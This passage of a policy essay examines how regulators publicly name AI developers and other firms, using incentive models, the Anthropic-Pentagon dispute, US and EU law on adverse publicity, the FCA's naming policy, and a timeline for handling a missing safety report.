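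Here *p*₁ is the chance that officials punish a developer that breaks the rule, *p*₀ is the chance that they punish one that obeys it, and *L* is the developer's loss if punished in either case. Suppose the loss is $5 billion, as in the earlier example, and officials punish 30 percent of developers that skip required tests and 2 percent of those that run them. The incentive to obey is then 0.28 × $5 billion, or $1.4 billion, which is more than the $300 million the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

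Now suppose that officials also punish developers for criticism, for their politics or for refusing a contract, so that 25 percent of the obedient ones are punished too. The incentive to run the tests falls to 0.05 × $5 billion, or $250 million, and the developer skips them. It fears the government more than before, but running the tests would lower its chance of punishment by only 5 percentage points, so its money is better spent on pleasing officials.

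Whether the US has reached this point depends on which court is right. Lin found that officials had punished speech, which would raise *p*₀, while the appeals court found that they had responded to a real problem with a supplier. Secrecy makes matters worse under either reading, because developers can't tell which conduct will get them into trouble. Publishing the framework's criteria would lower *p*₀, and the administration hasn't explained how it would harm security. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review.

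### Governments that disagree

Censure of a developer by one government can lead another to defend it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the act, from entering the country. WHOOP was a milder case within one government, since the health secretary was enthusiastic about wearables.

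Support from its home government did not stop Indonesia and Malaysia from blocking Grok in January, or keep X from restricting the image tool. A friendly government can complain, retaliate or award contracts, but it can't reopen another country's market. Foreign censure is therefore most likely to backfire when it isn't backed by the power to exclude the developer from a market, because the developer can gain sympathy at home and ignore the demand.

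Even within a single government, offices may treat the same developer differently. In mid-April, six weeks after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a risk, White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed the company. A developer in this position can reasonably focus on the office whose decision matters most to its business.

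### Governments that need the developer

Another difficulty, suggested by the talks over Mythos, is that a government may be reluctant to censure a company whose product it needs. In May the administration's lawyers were defending the supply-chain label in court while officials worked out how to adopt Mythos to defend against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon had also given itself six months to phase Claude out. A day after the formal designation, a Pentagon under secretary told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

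Lin treated this inconsistency as evidence that Pentagon officials did not truly fear sabotage, because they would not have kept negotiating with a developer they considered a saboteur. A regulator that published a finding that a developer's model was unsafe would face similar doubts if the rest of the government kept buying the model. Customers might trust the purchases more than the finding.

Dependence on Anthropic did not stop the Pentagon from acting against it. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers, which is probably why he could act. Officials are more likely to hesitate to censure a developer when it is well ahead of its competitors or when replacing it would take years. This hesitation is hard to document because there is no public record of a finding that an official decides not to publish.

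A close relationship with government can also be useful, because officials who work with a developer every week may learn of a problem early and can raise it without a fight. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it. In private negotiations, it also gave up most of its restrictions on military use, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after a request. Developers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that after winning in August, Anthropic said it remained focused on working productively with the government. It signed the White House accord four days after losing in September.

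But Hegseth also delivered his February ultimatum in private, and it failed. Anthropic told the Pentagon that removing the last two restrictions would erode its founding purpose, whereas OpenAI had to give up less than two weeks of open access. Private pressure, like a warning letter, seems to work when complying harms the developer less than defying. When the pressure is private, though, outsiders can't tell a request to fix a safety problem from a request for a political favour.

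Separating the government's role as a buyer from its role as a critic would ease both problems. An independent regulator has no contracts to protect, and developers are less likely to see that regulator's findings as a negotiating tactic. The three bills before Congress would instead place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and already controls which models may leave the country.

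## Legal limits on naming a company, and when to publish

A regulator with no contracts to protect can still wrongly accuse a company. The authority can return a fine that a court overturns, but no one can make customers forget the accusation.

In November 1959 the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told the public not to buy cranberries grown in Washington and Oregon, because they might contain a weed killer that caused cancer in rats. He would not say that other cranberries were safe, and he told a reporter he would not eat any that Thanksgiving. According to *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (Gellhorn, 1973), almost the whole national crop went unsold, although 99 percent of it later passed inspection. The government paid the growers about $9 million.

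Even a justified warning can destroy a company. In July 1971 the FDA learned that a man had died of botulism after eating Bon Vivant soup. It recalled 6,444 cans and soon extended the recall to all the company's products. Bon Vivant filed for bankruptcy within a month. Inspectors found the toxin in only five cans, but the company's records were too poor to show which others were safe.

That October, the FDA warned the public about Stokely-Van Camp's green beans because a boy had tested positive for botulism. The antibiotics he was taking for a cold had caused the false positive. The agency withdrew the warning after three days, but the company said it had lost millions of dollars.

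Campbell fared much better when it found the same toxin in its soup that summer. It told the FDA and started a recall, and the agency's announcements praised its cooperation. It must have helped that nobody had died, but the agency's wording probably helped too.

### Weak remedies in the United States

Gellhorn found that most US agencies had no standards for deciding when to publicise an accusation. He wanted them to ask whether the law authorised the publicity, whether the public needed it, whether a less harmful measure would work, how reliable the information was, and how much undeserved harm could follow. A federal advisory body on administrative procedure then urged agencies to publish rules on the subject. Almost forty years later, Cortez (2011) reported in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* that most still had no such rules.

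Courts rarely help companies that challenge agency publicity. Cortez looked at more than two dozen challenges and found that judges were reluctant to review it, mostly because they did not consider it "final agency action", the kind of decision they normally review. He wants Congress to classify publicity as final agency action when it is used as a punishment.

The Constitution offers developers little more protection. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shops a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not give a person the right to due process, and that the government must also take away something more concrete, such as a legal right. A developer therefore has a weak constitutional claim to a hearing if it only loses customers after a published finding, and a stronger claim if officials also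 bar it from contracts. Suing the federal government for defamation is hard too, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against it, excludes libel and slander.

US law is stricter when officials use other companies to punish someone for speaking. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. The NRA said she had hinted to one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if the insurer complied. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It ruled that officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, but may not coerce them into punishing the speaker. An appeals court later held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

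A regulator can therefore publish a finding that a developer skipped its tests and let customers draw their own conclusions. It takes a much greater legal risk if it threatens those customers in retaliation for the developer's criticism of the government, as the Californian judge's ruling for Anthropic illustrates.

### The right to be heard in the European Union

EU law gives companies more protection before publication. Under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, an EU institution must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would harm them. Article 94 of the AI Act extends the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules to model providers, normally giving them at least ten working days to respond. The newer fining rules allow at least 21 days. It is less clear that these rights cover a spokesman's remark, such as the European Commission's call in September for developers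 to get their house in order.

The EU treaties also require officials to keep professional secrets, and Article 78 of the AI Act specifically protects trade secrets and source code. The courts have applied professional secrecy to accusations as well. In *Pergan* (2007), the Commission wanted to publish a cartel decision that described the role of a company it could no longer fine. The EU's General Court did not allow it to publish those passages, because the company had no way to contest them. By the same reasoning, a decision against one AI developer should not accuse another that has no way to contest the accusation.

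A wronged company can sometimes get damages. In *Idromacchine* (2011), the same court awarded €20,000 to a supplier after the Commission published a claim that the supplier had delivered substandard tanks to a shipyard. The claim appeared in a notice opening a state aid case, and the Commission had not heard the supplier's side first. An award of that size would be symbolic for a frontier developer.

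These general limits matter because the AI Act's fining rules contain no publication clause. Competition law is an obvious model. Under it, the Commission must publish its final decisions, with business secrets removed, and usually announces its provisional objections with a warning that they do not prejudge the outcome.

### The British plan to name firms earlier

The UK has had the most detailed argument about timing. From 2001, the FSA and then the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced it as the regulator of financial firms' conduct, announced investigations only in "exceptional circumstances", which in practice meant one or two announcements a year. In February 2024 the FCA proposed to name a firm under investigation whenever this served the public interest, giving the firm one day's notice.

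The FCA's *Greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2024) gives three reasons for naming firms under investigation. Customers could protect themselves sooner, other firms could correct similar faults, and witnesses might come forward. Its best example was the British Steel pension scandal. Of the steelworkers who moved their pensions out of the scheme, 46 percent had received unsuitable advice. Steelworkers repeatedly asked the FCA whether they could trust their advisers, but it did not name the firms it was investigating.

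Firms replied that the public would treat an investigation as proof of guilt. About 65 percent of the FCA's cases had historically ended without action, and those that closed in 2023/24 had taken 42 months on average. A small firm could lose its customers and fail long before the FCA cleared it. In its *Response to FCA's CP24/2* (2024), the law firm BCLP also predicted a more adversarial relationship between firms and the regulator.

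The FCA answered that it now opened fewer cases and finished them faster. By June 2025, none of the investigations into regulated firms that it had opened since April 2023 had closed without action, according to the FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025). That is encouraging but not decisive, since some of those cases were still open and could still close without action.

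The evidence on harm was limited. The FCA found that share prices often did not react to its announcements, and that they typically fell when investors learned what a case might cost, for example in compensation. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton disagreed in *Increased transparency in enforcement*, arguing that leaving out a firm that had disclosed an investigation and solvency problems together might understate the harm. It also cited studies that found significant price falls after early action by Chinese and EU authorities. Neither side's share-price evidence covers small private firms, which were thought to be the most vulnerable.

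In November 2024 the FCA softened its plan. It would consider the harm to the firm, give it ten business days to respond and a further two before publication, and name only firms whose investigations began under the new policy. UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way to regulate* (2025) records that a House of Lords committee still found the case for change unconvincing. In March 2025 the FCA dropped the public-interest test for regulated firms, a reversal that the law firm Freshfields called "very unusual" in its *FCA publicity consultation* (2025).

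The FCA cited a lack of consensus, but the respondents were not representative of those affected. In the first round, firms, trade bodies and their advisers sent 104 of the 133 responses, and consumer and non-profit groups sent 12. In the second round, industry and its advisers sent 61 of 65.

The final policy keeps the old test for regulated firms and adds three exceptions. The FCA can name those it suspects of operating without authorisation, confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has already disclosed, and describe an investigation without naming anyone.

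### The first court test

The FCA soon used the power it had kept, deciding in August 2025 to name the Claims Protection Agency, which signed up motorists for compensation claims over car loans. The FCA suspected the firm of exaggerating likely payouts and failing to tell people they could claim for free.

FCA staff had first recommended an anonymous announcement because such problems were common in the industry. The decision-maker asked them to think again about the firm's customers, who stood to pay 30 percent of a much smaller payout than they expected. Customers who knew about the investigation could withdraw. The staff then recommended naming the firm.

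The firm sued and lost. *R (Claims Protection Agency Limited) v The Financial Conduct Authority* (Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan, 2026) explains that the FCA needs a reason to name a firm in addition to its reasons for announcing an investigation. The FCA believed that neither silence nor an anonymous announcement would properly protect these customers. The judge thought some of its reasoning was weak, but he held that this view was not unreasonable and said it was not for him to decide in the regulator's place.

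Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Dismisses Challenge To Naming Announcement By The FCA* (2025) notes that the firm had received only 24 hours' notice. The current guidance sets no minimum. But the court kept the firm's name secret until its attempts to appeal failed in January 2026. This protected the firm from an accusation that a judge might have found unlawful, though it also left customers without the warning for almost five months.

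### When to publish

An authority can name a company when it opens an investigation, when it reaches a provisional finding, or when it reaches a final one.

| | Opening | Provisional finding | Final finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest | After the main evidence is in | Slowest; 42 months on average for FCA cases closed in 2023/24 |
| Accuracy | Lowest | Higher, but the reply may change the result | Highest |
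| Fairness | The company may not yet know the case against it | The company can answer specific charges | The authority has considered the company's answer |
| Cooperation | Witnesses may come forward, but the company may become defensive | The company can still improve the outcome by correcting the breach | Private talks are easier, but the company can stall |

The earlier rule for choosing between private talks and a public demand left out the chance of being wrong. With that included, early publication makes sense when

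*g* × *h* × (*T* − *t*) > (1 − *g*) × *W* + *K*

where *g* is the chance that the company broke the rule, *h* is the harm a real breach does each day, *T* − *t* is the number of days that early publication saves, *W* is the damage from wrongly naming a company, and *K* is the value of lost cooperation.

Suppose a breach costs the public $100,000 a day, a wrongful accusation costs $50 million, and *K* is zero. When an investigation opens, *g* is 0.35 and publication would prevent 600 days of harm. The expected benefit is $21 million and the expected cost is $32.5 million, so the authority should wait. By the provisional finding, *g* is 0.9 and publication would prevent 150 days of harm. The expected benefit is now $13.5 million and the expected cost is $5 million, so the authority should publish.

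If the harm were $1 million a day, publishing when the case opens would be worth it, with a benefit of $210 million. That is why the FDA could reasonably warn people about botulism before it was certain. The 0.35 figure is taken from the FCA's old rate of cases that led to action. It is probably too low, because a regulator may drop a case against a guilty company for lack of evidence.

Announcing an investigation without naming the company is a useful compromise in an industry with thousands of firms, but it works badly for frontier AI, which has few developers. If an authority said it was investigating "a leading developer", journalists would soon guess which one, and some would guess wrong.

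### Incident reports

Naming a company can also reduce the information that developers give an authority. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reputational damage among the reasons developers may not report safety incidents, along with legal liability, loss of trade secrets, and fear that rivals will not report theirs. The paper argues from incentives and does not measure how much reporting would fall.

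Consider a developer that would lose $50 million if an authority named it after it reported an incident. If it says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that the incident comes out anyway, at a cost of $300 million. Silence has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer keeps quiet. If an anonymous report would cost it only $5 million, it reports. (All these figures are invented.)

Kolt and colleagues propose naming the developer in reports sent to government, but removing the name from potentially damaging reports sent to other developers and outside experts. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. They also suggest legal protection for those that report and penalties for misreporting. They concede that readers may recognise a developer from the tests described in a report, which is a serious problem when there are so few developers.

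Anonymity also prevents customers from protecting themselves from a fault, because they do not know whose model has it. An authority could keep names out of routine incident summaries but publish them when users face a continuing danger. It could also name developers that have hidden incidents, so that hiding an incident would be riskier than reporting it.

### A missing safety report, step by step

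Suppose a developer's published framework promises a safety report with every major release, and the law makes the promise binding. On day 0, the developer releases a new model without a safety report. The notice periods below follow the FCA's softened plan.

| Day | Document | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Private notice | The promise, word for word; the release date; where officials looked for the report; the correction they want; the date for a reply; the next step |
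| 17 | Company's reply | Which facts it accepts or disputes; any reason the promise did not apply; the report, or a date for it; any trade secrets to withhold |
| 24 | Finding, sent to the company first | The duty and the breach; the evidence; an answer to each point in the reply; what officials did not examine; how to appeal |
| 28 | Publication | A one-page summary; the finding without trade secrets; the company's response; the deadline and the consequence of missing it |
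| 58 | Company's proof of correction | The report; the date of each test; an account of why it was late; the name of the executive responsible |
| 65 | Closure or escalation notice | For closure, what the company corrected and when; for escalation, what is still missing, the next sanction, the legal power behind it and its date |

The private notice takes little time and catches simple mistakes, such as officials overlooking a report. If there is evidence that the model poses an immediate danger, the authority should skip this step and use its emergency powers.

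If the developer publishes the report on day 10, before the authority has reached a finding, the authority should still publish a short finding that the report was late and is now available. Otherwise, any developer could release its model first and write the report only if it received a letter.

The developer might instead reply that its promise did not cover this model, much as OpenAI argued about GPT-5.3-Codex. The authority then has to explain why the wording does cover it. If the wording is ambiguous, the authority should drop the accusation, tell all developers how it will read such promises in future, and require this developer to rewrite its framework.

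The finding should say that the developer failed to publish a report. It should not call the model unsafe, because officials have not tested it. When reporters call, officials should not go beyond what is in the finding. Flemming's answer about Thanksgiving was not part of any formal finding, yet most of the country followed his example.

The dates of the tests matter because a report written in week eight can hide that nobody ran the tests before release. If the dates show this, the authority has found a second and more serious breach. It should send the developer a new private notice about that breach and give it a chance to reply, even as it closes the case on the missing report.

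The authority should threaten only a sanction it has the power and the will to impose. If it closes the case, it should send the closure notice to everyone who received the finding and put the notice at the top of the original web page. It should do the same with a correction if a court overturns the finding.
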